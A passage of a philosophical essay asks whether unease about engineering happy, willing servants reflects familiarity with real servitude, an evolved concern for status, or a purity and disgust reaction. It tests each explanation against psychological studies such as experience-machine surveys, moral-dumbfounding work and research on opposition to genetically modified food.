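The familiarity explanation also assumes that people can be told a servant is happy and not quite believe it. Researchers have tested a similar assumption using Nozick's experience machine. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that would give you whatever experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank, believing that everything was real. He thought we would refuse to plug in because we value more than how life feels from the inside, and the common objection to hedonism relies on this view.

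People may refuse to plug in for reasons other than valuing reality, such as a fear that the machine will break down, although Nozick's story excludes that. Philosophers call it imaginative resistance when someone can't or won't accept what a story stipulates. Dan Weijers asked people for their reasons in a study published in 2014, and 9% of those against plugging in said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. This is a fair response to Nozick's original story, in which users come out every two years to choose new experiences, but it isn't evidence that the people who gave it value reality for its own sake.

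Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by telling 72 American undergraduates that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. A third were told nothing about their real lives, a third that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The table converts the results reported in The Chronicle of Higher Education into numbers of students, assuming 24 in each group.

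| What students heard about their real life | Wanted to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% (13 of 24) |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% (3 of 24) |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% (12 of 24) |

If most people cared above all about reality, most of the participants told they would be millionaires outside the machine should have chosen to leave. De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has, and argued that the same bias makes people refuse Nozick's machine. His groups were small, and the first and last differed by only one student's answer. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he restated the argument, adding that people may also be averse to risk and that some users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find their lives there meaningful.

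Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, thought that status quo bias distorted even the reversed stories. He tried to remove it by asking participants what would be best for Boris himself, a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% of the 82 people asked chose the machine. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, conclude that the large majority for reality disappears once the story is "clean". A critic could answer that the new story also distracts readers, who may suppose that a stranger called Boris has a dull life to go back to.

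The BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024) describes a survey in which Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about Nozick's machine and about an "experience pill" that works similarly but lets the user stay in the world. About half accepted the pill, but fewer than a third would plug into the machine. Some of the resistance to the machine therefore seems to have been resistance to lying in a tank.

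A reader who imagines being a willing servant, such as a laundress, may think mainly of the ambitions she would lose, but the designed person never had them. Now suppose the reverse: you are a contented nurse, and a doctor tells you that a company chose your genes so that you would love nursing. He offers you a pill that will make you want to be a barrister instead. Many nurses would refuse it. Their refusal would show how much of the horror of becoming a willing servant comes from the thought of losing one's current desires, although it wouldn't show that the company had acted well.

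The experiments don't support the stronger claim that the unease would vanish if people fully accepted the story. Nearly half of Weijers's participants still chose reality for Boris. He also asked only what was good for Boris, and people might agree that the laundress is doing well but still object to what her makers did. Researchers could check this by asking people first how happy they think she is, then whether it was wrong to make her. If those who are sure she is happy object as often as those who doubt it, that would count against the familiarity explanation.

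Petersen is a difficult case for this explanation, since he still sometimes feels uneasy even though he thinks the servant would be happy. He compares this to being afraid to walk across a transparent bridge that one "knows" is safe. The comparison explains how the feeling could persist in someone who no longer believes the servant is secretly miserable. But we know the bridge is safe because engineers have tested it, and nobody has a comparable test for whether making a servant is wrong.

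### Status as an evolved taste

In the interview that rgb quotes, Carl Shulman offers an explanation that does not depend on any mistake about what the servant feels. He says humans care about status and their own survival because of their evolutionary history, and "then we generalise them into moral principles". We come to think that every other creature should want and have status and dignity. A solitary species would not care about status, and among social insects, sterile members of the colony readily sacrifice themselves for their relatives.

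Street similarly suggests that if we had evolved like social insects, we might have felt an overwhelming pull towards the good of the whole community and valued our own survival only as far as it was useful. Our considered moral judgements would then presumably have been different too. Philosophers among such creatures might admire the designed person and think something was wrong with her customers.

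Shulman compares the desire for status with our desires about food and temperature. Evolution made us like a certain range of skin temperatures, but we could probably manage without that desire if we knew enough to keep warm for other reasons, and he doesn't think it would be terrible to lack it. Some people are hungry for power and others are very humble, and he sees nothing obviously terrible about being humble either.

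An evolutionary explanation of this kind at least weakens the argument that an attitude is justified because many people share it. Derek Parfit argued that if evolution would have given all of us an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no evidence that it is justified. Kahane thinks this is too cautious. He thinks a belief loses its justification altogether if it rests only on an intuition that evolution explains.

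But it is hard to confine this argument to our concern about rank. People who defend making the designed person usually say that her happiness is good and that her suffering would be bad. Natural selection explains why we value pleasure and dread pain at least as easily as it explains why we care about rank. Kahane complains that writers who use evolution against their opponents' values rarely check whether the same argument would undermine their own. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. If someone persuades him that his own grass is nothing special, he could start counting all the grass in the world, but he would do better to stop counting. Likewise, if caring about one's own status is only an evolved quirk, extending the concern to everybody doesn't improve it. A utilitarian who extends his concern for his own pleasure to everybody's has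 the same problem.

*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* also argues against debunkers that if people sometimes come to a moral belief because they recognise a good reason for it, an account of only its biological causes is incomplete, as it would be for our beliefs about mathematics. Abolitionists and slaveholders had the same evolved dislike of low rank. They differed partly because abolitionists had thought about whether it was right to impose on others what nobody would accept for himself. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to someone who would accept servitude, but it is more than a desire for status.

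Such debunking arguments also have force only against people who think that moral truth is independent of our attitudes, as Kahane notes. Someone who agrees with Street can accept that our concern for dignity has a biological origin and still value dignity. On one view that Street describes, what a person has reason to do depends on what she herself would judge after full reflection. The laundress might then have no reason to regret her life, and we might still have reason not to make anyone like her.

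Shulman still thinks it can be wrong to design a mind to want to be another's property, even if it then consents. He also thinks it would be wrong to instil some convenient desires, such as a desire to seek out pain when part of the mind strongly opposes it. His argument weakens the objection about the designed person's lowly position, but he leaves room for other objections.

### Retrievers

If people object to engineered willingness only because they suspect hidden misery, they shouldn't object when the servant's enjoyment is beyond doubt. As this familiarity explanation predicts, hardly anybody thinks breeders did wrong by designing Labradors to love fetching, which the dogs plainly enjoy.

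Bales has another explanation. Labradors are not willing servants in his sense, because many of their desires don't depend on what humans want. Even when fetching, they often want to continue after their owner wants to stop. He adds that Labradors are much less intelligent than humans, so respecting their kind of agency probably demands less of us.

We therefore can't use ordinary retrievers to decide between the two accounts. Suppose breeders produced a dog that wanted only what its owner wanted. It would sit wagging its tail in front of a full water bowl and not want to drink until it saw that its owner wanted it to. Many people would find this dog disturbing even if they were certain it was happy, which favours Bales's account. A defender of the familiarity explanation could reply that nobody has met such a dog either, and that we may be imagining an ordinary dog that is thirsty and afraid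 to drink.

### The animal that wants to be eaten

Douglas Adams's talking animal, bred to want diners to eat it, is a harder test. It says clearly what it wants, so we have no reason to doubt that it is willing. If our unease about willing servants came only from such doubt, the animal should not make us uneasy.

Arthur Dent, the human newcomer at the table, is appalled. In the passage Petersen quotes, he calls it heartless to eat an animal that is standing there inviting him to. His companion Zaphod answers that it is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. Arthur says that isn't the point, then admits that maybe it is, and decides not to think about it. Many readers share his reaction. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, mentions a similar story about a pig and thinks the prospect of beings who enjoy subservience causes some of the same discomfort.

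The prediction seems to fail, but a defender of the familiarity explanation has some replies. We know that frightened cattle struggle to escape, and a few lines of cheerful dialogue may not make us forget it. Arthur also has to think about eating someone he has just been talking to, which people may find disgusting whatever the animal wants. The animal's case also differs from a laundress's because the animal dies.

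If the animal came to the table and offered, with the same enthusiasm, to be milked, the scene would still be odd but much less disturbing. So most of what upsets us in Adams's version seems to be that the animal throws its life away for somebody's dinner. Petersen can accept this, because he thinks Adams's case is probably impermissible and that it would be wrong to design people to crave tasks that are dangerous for them. But nobody needs to believe that the animal is secretly reluctant to be horrified by the original scene. Zaphod also has a point, since most diners eat steak from animals that did not agree to be eaten.

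### Students who approve

If the familiarity explanation is right, people should object less to willing servants who are less like human beings. Consistent with this, Chomanski says in a footnote to his 2019 paper that condemnation of servile machines is far from universal, because many of his students firmly support designing them when he first presents the problem.

This is weak evidence. He gives no numbers, and students who chose a course on technology may like machines more than most people do. They may also have approved because they doubted that a machine could feel or want anything. If so, their answers are not evidence about a servant who can. He also doesn't report what they thought about designing a human to serve.

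The report does count against philosophers who assume everyone shares their unease. Kahane mentions Tim Mulgan's similar point about the experience machine. Many undergraduates are not convinced by Nozick's objection to hedonism, but few of these students become professional philosophers, so agreement within the profession is weaker evidence than it seems. If students who are happy with servile machines tend to become engineers, philosophers may discuss willing servants mostly with people who share their discomfort.

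### A rule for human beings

If the familiarity explanation is correct, people have poor grounds for thinking it wrong to make a servant who is certain to be happy. They could still have excellent grounds for a rule against making human servants at all, because outside a thought experiment nobody can be certain that a servant will be happy.

An invented example shows how much our judgement depends on what we know beforehand. Employers present 1,000 women who, they say, love to serve, but only 50 of them really do. Careful inspectors recognise all 50 but are also fooled by a tenth of the other 950. They therefore pass 145 women, and 95 of these, about two-thirds, do not love to serve. We should therefore doubt that a woman loves to serve even if she has passed the inspection.

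Now suppose a laboratory can design people so reliably that 950 of the 1,000 really love to serve. The same inspectors, no better at their job than before, pass 955, of whom only five are unhappy, about one in 190. A rule that assumed every apparently willing servant was miserable would nearly always be wrong. Evidence from plantations and prison camps would be the wrong guide to beings whose nature differs from ours in a known way.

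The designed person is somewhere between these two groups. She gets hungry and loves her sister like anyone else, so we can learn a good deal about her from other people, but not how she feels about service. We would also have reason to distrust the first company to announce that it had designed such women, since, like Cartwright's readers, it would profit if the claim were believed.

Bales worries about making the same mistake with machines. He claims that agency itself calls for respect, but he also points out that artificial servants would live in human society and that humans would decide how to treat them. He thinks this makes some reliance on human values reasonable, whereas it might not be reasonable if we were judging an alien civilisation from a distance. A human servant would live even more closely with us, and her neighbours would have to decide whether to invite her to dinner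 and whether her customers were taking advantage of her.

Bales also disputes Petersen's low opinion of gut reactions. People can reflect on a reaction and refine it, and instinctive sympathy helped drive many of the moral reforms we now welcome. He thinks we should consider where such feelings have led people right and wrong, rather than simply ignore them. Northerners who read Douglass's *Narrative* were right to be moved by it, although many had never met a slave.

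## Whether the feeling is a purity reaction

The northerners whom Douglass moved were responding to suffering. People who object to making the designed person may instead be having a purity reaction, which is disapproval of an act because it seems defiling or unnatural, whether or not it harms anyone. Her makers chose an embryo's genes, and many people dislike the thought of anyone doing that for any purpose. Perhaps the objectors recoil from any tampering with human bodies and minds, and look for a reason afterwards.

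Someone can have a purity reaction without misunderstanding the story. She can be certain that the laundress is happy and still feel that nobody should have altered the laundress's genes.

### Condemning what harms nobody

Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, trace psychologists' interest in purity to the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who interviewed people in Chicago and Brahmins in India. Both groups condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins thought it wrong for a son to eat chicken soon after his father's death. The Brahmins explained this in terms of polluting the soul and defiling the body.

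The psychologist Jonathan Haidt then wrote stories about acts that offend people but apparently hurt nobody. In the most famous one, a brother and sister have loving, consensual sex and use contraception. When participants said a child might be deformed, the experimenter reminded them of the contraception, and he dismissed their other reasons similarly. Eventually they ran out of reasons, but most still thought the couple had done wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that an intuition had produced the judgement and the reasons came later.

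Conversations about the designed person often go much the same way. Someone says she must be unhappy and learns that she isn't, then says she must be trapped and learns that she can leave. But people can run out of reasons for sound judgements too. Many who think it's wrong to break a promise to a dead friend would struggle to say whom it hurts, and they don't find broken promises disgusting.

Haidt and Jesse Graham's moral foundations theory counts purity as one of five innate foundations of morality, alongside harm, fairness, loyalty and authority. According to the theory, the purity mechanism works mainly through disgust and first kept our ancestors away from poisonous food and diseased corpses. It later came to react to symbolic pollution too, such as offences against God or the natural order. If this mechanism makes people condemn the laundry company, their belief has an off-track cause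 in Kahane's sense, because a disposition to avoid corpses has no obvious connection with whether a company has wronged a woman.

### Nine meanings of purity

Gray and colleagues doubt that any such mechanism exists. They examined 158 papers that defined moral purity and found about nine meanings, from avoiding germs to respecting God. The average paper combined three or four of them. About three-quarters of the definitions contrasted purity with harm, which leaves largely open what purity is.

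Most of the nine meanings of purity don't fit the laundress. She carries no disease, her makers broke no sexual taboo, and she has excellent self-control. The closest is maintaining the natural order, which appeared in 87 of the papers, but calling her a violation of that order means little more than that her origin seems unnatural.

Gray and colleagues argue that people condemn impure acts because they see harm in them, even when a researcher has removed the harm from the story. They cite correlations above 0.86 between people's ratings of how impure and how harmful various acts are. The Brahmins, for example, believed that a son who ate chicken would seriously harm his father by keeping his soul from the afterlife.

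If this is right, people who find the laundress's design defiling probably also think it harms her. The purity explanation then becomes the familiarity explanation, that people are picturing a misery that isn't there. That leaves the sceptic with one way to discredit the feeling instead of two.

An essay published by SPSP, an association of personality and social psychologists, objects that this doesn't explain why people see harm in different places. The objection has some force here, because the designed person and her natural twin lead equally pleasant lives. Anyone who sees only the designed person as a victim must be reacting to how she came about, and the reaction could be to the tampering or to the motives behind it.

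### Repugnance as wisdom

Leon Kass, an American physician and philosopher, thinks such reactions deserve trust. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), an essay against human cloning, he wrote that nobody can fully justify our horror at father-daughter incest, even with consent, or at eating human flesh. He argued that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He also had willing servants in mind, writing in 2001 that people dehumanised as in *Brave New World* would not be miserable, and would not care if they knew what they had lost.

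A German case from the same year seems to support him. Armin Meiwes killed and ate a man who had answered his advertisement and agreed to be eaten. Hardly anyone needs an argument before condemning this. Piazza (2017) asks whether our disgust at Meiwes is related to our judgement that he acted immorally, and whether moral "disgust" is the same emotion people feel at blood or rotten flesh. A reader with no sense of disgust could still condemn Meiwes, since he killed a man whose wish to be eaten was probably a sign of illness. Kass's own examples are similar. In father-daughter incest, for instance, the daughter depends on her father, so her consent is doubtful whatever anyone feels about incest. Since there are also reasons to condemn these acts, the cases give less support for trusting repugnance where the reasons are in dispute.

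Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he added that this was not always for the better. He himself argued against in vitro fertilisation in 1971, seven years before the first child conceived that way was born. Millions more have been born since, and few people are repelled by them.

Petersen thinks that "unnatural" often means only "new enough to make us wary and uncomfortable". He quotes Douglas Adams's rule that whatever exists when you are born seems normal, and whatever people invent after you turn thirty-five is against the natural order. He agrees that it is often wise to be wary of strange things, but he doesn't think we should reject them just for being strange, since earlier generations would have found artificial hearts distressing too.

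The change in opinion about interracial marriage supports his stronger claim, that gut reactions have a poor record. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958 and 94% did in 2021. But to judge how reliable a feeling is, we also need to know how often it was right. Suppose people recoil from 80% of the new practices that are wrong and from 60% of the harmless ones. Someone who thought a practice was equally likely to be wrong or harmless should then raise the probability that it's wrong only from 50% to 57% on learning that people recoil from it. Petersen's examples give us reason to think people recoil from many harmless practices, but they don't show how often people recoil from wrong ones. If people recoiled from nearly every wrong practice and few harmless ones, Kass would be right to take the feeling seriously.

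### The glass bridge

Petersen's comparison with a transparent bridge fits the purity explanation particularly well, because the sight of the drop frightens the walker whatever he believes about the glass. Disgust also persists despite what people believe. In 1986, the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues found that people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, though they knew it was fudge.

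We can find out what frightens the walker on the glass bridge by covering the glass with carpet. If he then crosses calmly, he was afraid of the transparency, since the carpet makes the bridge no safer. In an equivalent test for the laundress, we would hide or remove the tampering and leave her servitude unchanged. If people then stopped objecting, that would support the purity explanation.

We should first ask whether disgust can change moral judgements at all. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often". Some of them then condemned a student described only as often picking interesting topics for discussion, and one explained that the student seemed to be "up to something".

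Later work suggests the effect is small. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments in which researchers disgusted people with something irrelevant, such as a bad smell, and asked them for moral judgements. On average, disgust made the judgements harsher by 0.11 of a standard deviation. When they corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the effect vanished (−0.01).

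This is good evidence that a bad smell in the room isn't what makes people condemn the laundry company. It is weaker evidence about disgust at the act itself, which Landy and Goodwin did not set out to measure. A person who feels sick at the thought of an edited embryo knows what is causing the feeling, and she may take it as a reason to think the editing is wrong.

### A scientist who copies his mind

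Technologies that alter human minds are a closer comparison. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) asked 952 people in four studies about a scientist who transfers his consciousness to a computer. Tiny machines enter his brain and replace his neurons one at a time, while the computer copies what each neuron does. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

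The participants also answered questions about their moral outlook, their interest in science fiction and, in the last two studies below, how easily sexual matters disgusted them. The table shows how many points condemnation rose (+) or fell (−) with each one-point increase in a measure, after adjusting for the other measures in the analysis.

| Participants | Concern for purity | Interest in science fiction | Sexual disgust |
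|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans online | +0.25 | −0.10 | – |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | +0.27 | −0.24 | – |
| 221 visitors to the same library | +0.27 | −0.29 | +0.20 |
| 303 Finnish students online | +0.14 | −0.21 | +0.17 |

The scientist acts on himself and nobody gains a servant, so people who care about purity can't have been objecting to servitude when they condemned him. Their condemnation is some evidence that concern for purity makes people hostile to technology that interferes with minds. But the relationship is modest. By the American figure, two people three points apart in concern for purity would differ by about three-quarters of a point in how strongly they condemned him.

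The participants did not find the story very disgusting either. In both studies for which Laakasuo and colleagues give figures, they rated his actions below 3 out of 7 on average for how disgusting or "dirty" they were. Participants' sensitivity to germs and decay made no difference, and neither did replacing the injection with a capsule. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people may object to treating a mind as an instrument, which would make the reaction closer to Kant's objection to using people merely as means than to disgust at rotten meat. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo says his group has repeated the sexual-disgust result "over and over again" without being able to explain it.

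People interested in science fiction tended to approve more of mind uploading, as we would expect from Petersen's remark about new technology. But people may read science fiction because they already like the idea of uploading minds. They may also have read *Brave New World*, which is unlikely to have made them more favorable to breeding people for servitude.

### Tomatoes and dolphins

People who think it is wrong to make the designed person often say that no amount of happiness would excuse it. Many opponents of genetically modified food also refuse to weigh benefits. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and income. Of the 803 who passed two attention checks and answered consistently, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Of these opponents, 71% were "absolutists",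 who agreed that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks.

Participants then read about people eating modified food, such as a woman whose tomatoes contained genes to keep them fresh, and rated how disgusted they felt from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. This put absolutists 0.53 standard deviations above other opponents and 1.51 above supporters. Absolutists were also more easily disgusted in general, by 0.33 standard deviations compared with other opponents and 0.70 compared with supporters.

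Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the survey and argued that perceived risk explained thirty times more of the variation in absolutists' moral judgements than disgust did. The original researchers rejected this. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* likewise argues that people oppose modified food because they think it unsafe and not worth having. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), however, in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people in the United States, France and Germany and found that most opponents in each country said they would prohibit such food regardless of its risks and benefits, including 93.1% in France and 87.4% in Germany. People who say they would prohibit something whatever its benefits might not do so if they were sure of the benefits.

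Edward Royzman and two colleagues objected in 2017 that the questionnaire behind the disgust findings measured many kinds of discomfort. They asked instead about reactions specific to disgust, such as feeling like gagging, and found almost no correlation with opposition to modified food. People's ratings of how "disgusting" various unpleasant things were still predicted their opposition (a correlation of 0.25), but among the feelings, how creepy they found those things was the best predictor.

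This matters for the laundress, because creepiness is a response to a possible threat that we can't yet identify. A reader who finds the laundry company creepy may suspect that it has bad intentions, and he has some grounds, since the company chooses its workers' desires before they are born. Petersen himself called the practice "fishy", which also suggests suspicion more than nausea.

Scott and colleagues also asked about fishing that kills dolphins, and 72% of those who answered consistently were absolutely opposed. Anger, but not disgust, distinguished these absolutists from other opponents. An absolute objection can therefore come from concern for a victim, so someone whose mind no benefit would change isn't necessarily reacting to impurity. Researchers could ask people whether the designed person makes them angry with the company or disgusted by the procedure, though Royzman's results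 suggest that they should word the question carefully.

They could also vary the number of laundresses. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people condemn harmful acts much more when the harm is greater, but that the amount or frequency of an impure act affects their judgements far less. If making a thousand laundresses seems hardly worse than making one, that suggests a purity reaction. It isn't proof, since a strict Kantian may also think the number hardly matters.

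### Laundry, philosophy and tobacco

The most direct way to separate the explanations is to vary the means and the desire independently. The makers either edit an embryo's genes or shape an ordinary child's desires through speech alone, using stories, songs and conversation. Either way, they produce a wish to serve people by doing their laundry, a love of philosophy or a dislike of tobacco. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it fully accounts for people's objections, with two further cases at the end.

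| What the makers do | Purity reaction | Familiarity explanation | Concern about subjection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit genes for laundry service | Objection | Objection | Objection |
| Edit genes for philosophy | Objection | Little or none | Little or none |
| Edit genes against tobacco | Objection | Little or none | Little or none |
| Use speech for laundry service | Little or none | Objection | Objection |
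| Use speech for philosophy | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Use speech against tobacco | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Edit genes for laundry service, with decades of proof that such people are happy | Objection | Objection fades | Objection |
| Edit genes to remove an inborn urge to obey | Objection | Little or none | Approval |

The familiarity explanation and a real concern about subjection predict the same answers in the first six rows. We know people who love philosophy or hate tobacco, so we don't suspect they are secretly miserable, and neither desire puts anyone under someone else's control. Only the decades of proof distinguish the two explanations.

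Several explanations may be partly true, and the first six rows would show how much each contributes. Suppose people rate wrongness from 1 to 7, giving editing against tobacco a 2, speech against tobacco a 1, editing for laundry a 6 and speech for laundry a 5. Editing then adds one point whichever desire the makers choose, and laundry adds four points whichever means they use. Purity could explain the extra point for editing but not the extra four for laundry.

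Petersen thinks that people who vividly picture his Person-o-Matic, an imagined machine for making people, will be inclined to forbid nearly all its buttons, including those for ordinary babies. A purity reaction would explain that. But he also thinks our intuitions are most strongly against the buttons for people who love menial work. Disgust at the machine can't explain that difference, because the same machine makes all of these people.

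Purpose also affects people's judgments in surveys about real technologies. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes before birth to treat a serious disease the baby would otherwise be born with, but only 19% thought so if the aim was to make the baby more intelligent. A defender of the purity explanation could reply that curing a disease restores the natural order, whereas raising intelligence disturbs it. That is fair if the defender has said in advance which changes count as restoring the natural order. Otherwise the defender can adjust the answer to fit any survey, which is Gray and colleagues' complaint about purity in general.

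Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) held the means constant by asking young, healthy people only about drugs. In four studies, participants were much less willing to take a drug to improve a trait they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than to take one to improve their memory. This difference disappeared when an advertisement presented the drug as helping them to be themselves. If people had simply been averse to putting chemicals into their brains, the trait should not have mattered.

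A central desire to serve is about as fundamental as a trait can be, so these results help to explain why people would hate to become the altered adult, but not why they object to making the designed person. Riis and his colleagues also found that people's ratings of how morally acceptable a drug was predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Similarly, a reader's horror at the thought of becoming a laundress may be poor evidence of whether she thinks the makers did wrong.

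Most people feel something closer to pity than revulsion toward the natural twin. This counts against a version of the purity explanation in which people find servility itself degrading, and so object to the desire as well as to the editing, because they should then recoil from her too.

### Reversing the change

The row about removing an urge to obey applies an idea from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). They argue that people who think it would be bad either to raise or to lower some quantity, such as human intelligence, should explain why the present amount happens to be best. If they can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

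Suppose people expect that engineering the next generation to be more willing to serve would turn out badly. Many would also object to making it less willing, since hospitals and families depend on people who will do things for others. They might explain that our institutions developed around people as they are, so a large change in either direction is risky. That may be a good reason to be careful about changing whole populations, but it is no reason to object to one laundress.

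Williams syndrome makes the single case easier to imagine. People with the syndrome are missing about two dozen genes from one chromosome. They are often extraordinarily friendly and trusting, and their parents worry that strangers will exploit them. The syndrome has other effects, including heart disease, but only the trustfulness matters here. A mother might welcome a treatment that made her son more wary, though some parents would refuse it because they love their child as he is. The same mother would be horrified by a company that made other children more trusting so that they would buy whatever its salesmen offered. If tampering were all she minded, she should object to the treatment too.

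Bostrom and Ord also proposed a double reversal. They imagined a poison in the water that lowers everyone's intelligence, and a genetic therapy that permanently raises it by just enough to compensate. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become cleverer than they were originally unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would try to bring their intelligence back down to the original level, which suggests that level was not the best one.

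A similar case can be constructed for willingness. Suppose a pollutant makes children selfish, and a town votes for a genetic therapy that makes them more willing to help. When the pollutant clears, the town's children will be more obliging than children are today. Many people would leave them that way, even though a therapy made them more eager to serve. The town chose the therapy to protect everyone, whereas the laundry company chose a woman's desires to suit itself. Anyone who accepts the children but condemns the company seems to object to the company's reasons or its power, since neither an aversion to tampering nor a bias towards the present would explain the difference.

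The test is limited here because Bostrom and Ord designed it for claims about good and bad consequences. A Kantian can object to the company without believing that the world contains the right amount of willingness to serve.

### What disgust would discredit

If disgust at tampering causes the feeling, people who have no other reason to condemn the designed person's makers should become less confident that the makers did wrong. They would be like someone who is afraid to cross a glass walkway but crosses easily once the glass is covered.

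Even if the feeling is a purity reaction, the arguments that don't depend on it would be as good or bad as before. The altered adult refused, and her later approval can't count as consent, whatever anyone feels about brain surgery. The townspeople who lost their tax vote to 500 deferential women would have the same complaint if the company had made the women deferential through upbringing alone.

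An argument is harder to defend against this suspicion if we accept its premises partly because of how the laundress's case strikes us. One example is the Kantian premise that choosing someone's ends only because they will be useful to you treats her merely as a means. If disgust makes that premise seem obvious, the argument is also in doubt. We can check whether it does by looking for a case with the same structure but no laboratory.

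King Frederick William I of Prussia, who collected unusually tall soldiers, is said to have married them to tall women in the hope of breeding more. A landlord might try the same method to breed willing servants. He introduces his most obliging maid to his most obliging footman and pays for the wedding, hoping that their daughter will want to serve him. The couple marry for love, no one edits the daughter's genes, and she would not have existed without his scheme. She grows up happy and eager to serve, as he planned.

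Many people will think the landlord has treated her as livestock, though some will see him only as a meddling matchmaker with an ugly motive. If they condemn him nearly as much as they condemn the company, disgust at edited genes can't explain their objection to the company. If they condemn him much less, they should ask whether it is because his method was less reliable, because her parents chose each other freely, or because nobody touched an embryo. The first two could be good reasons to judge him less harshly.
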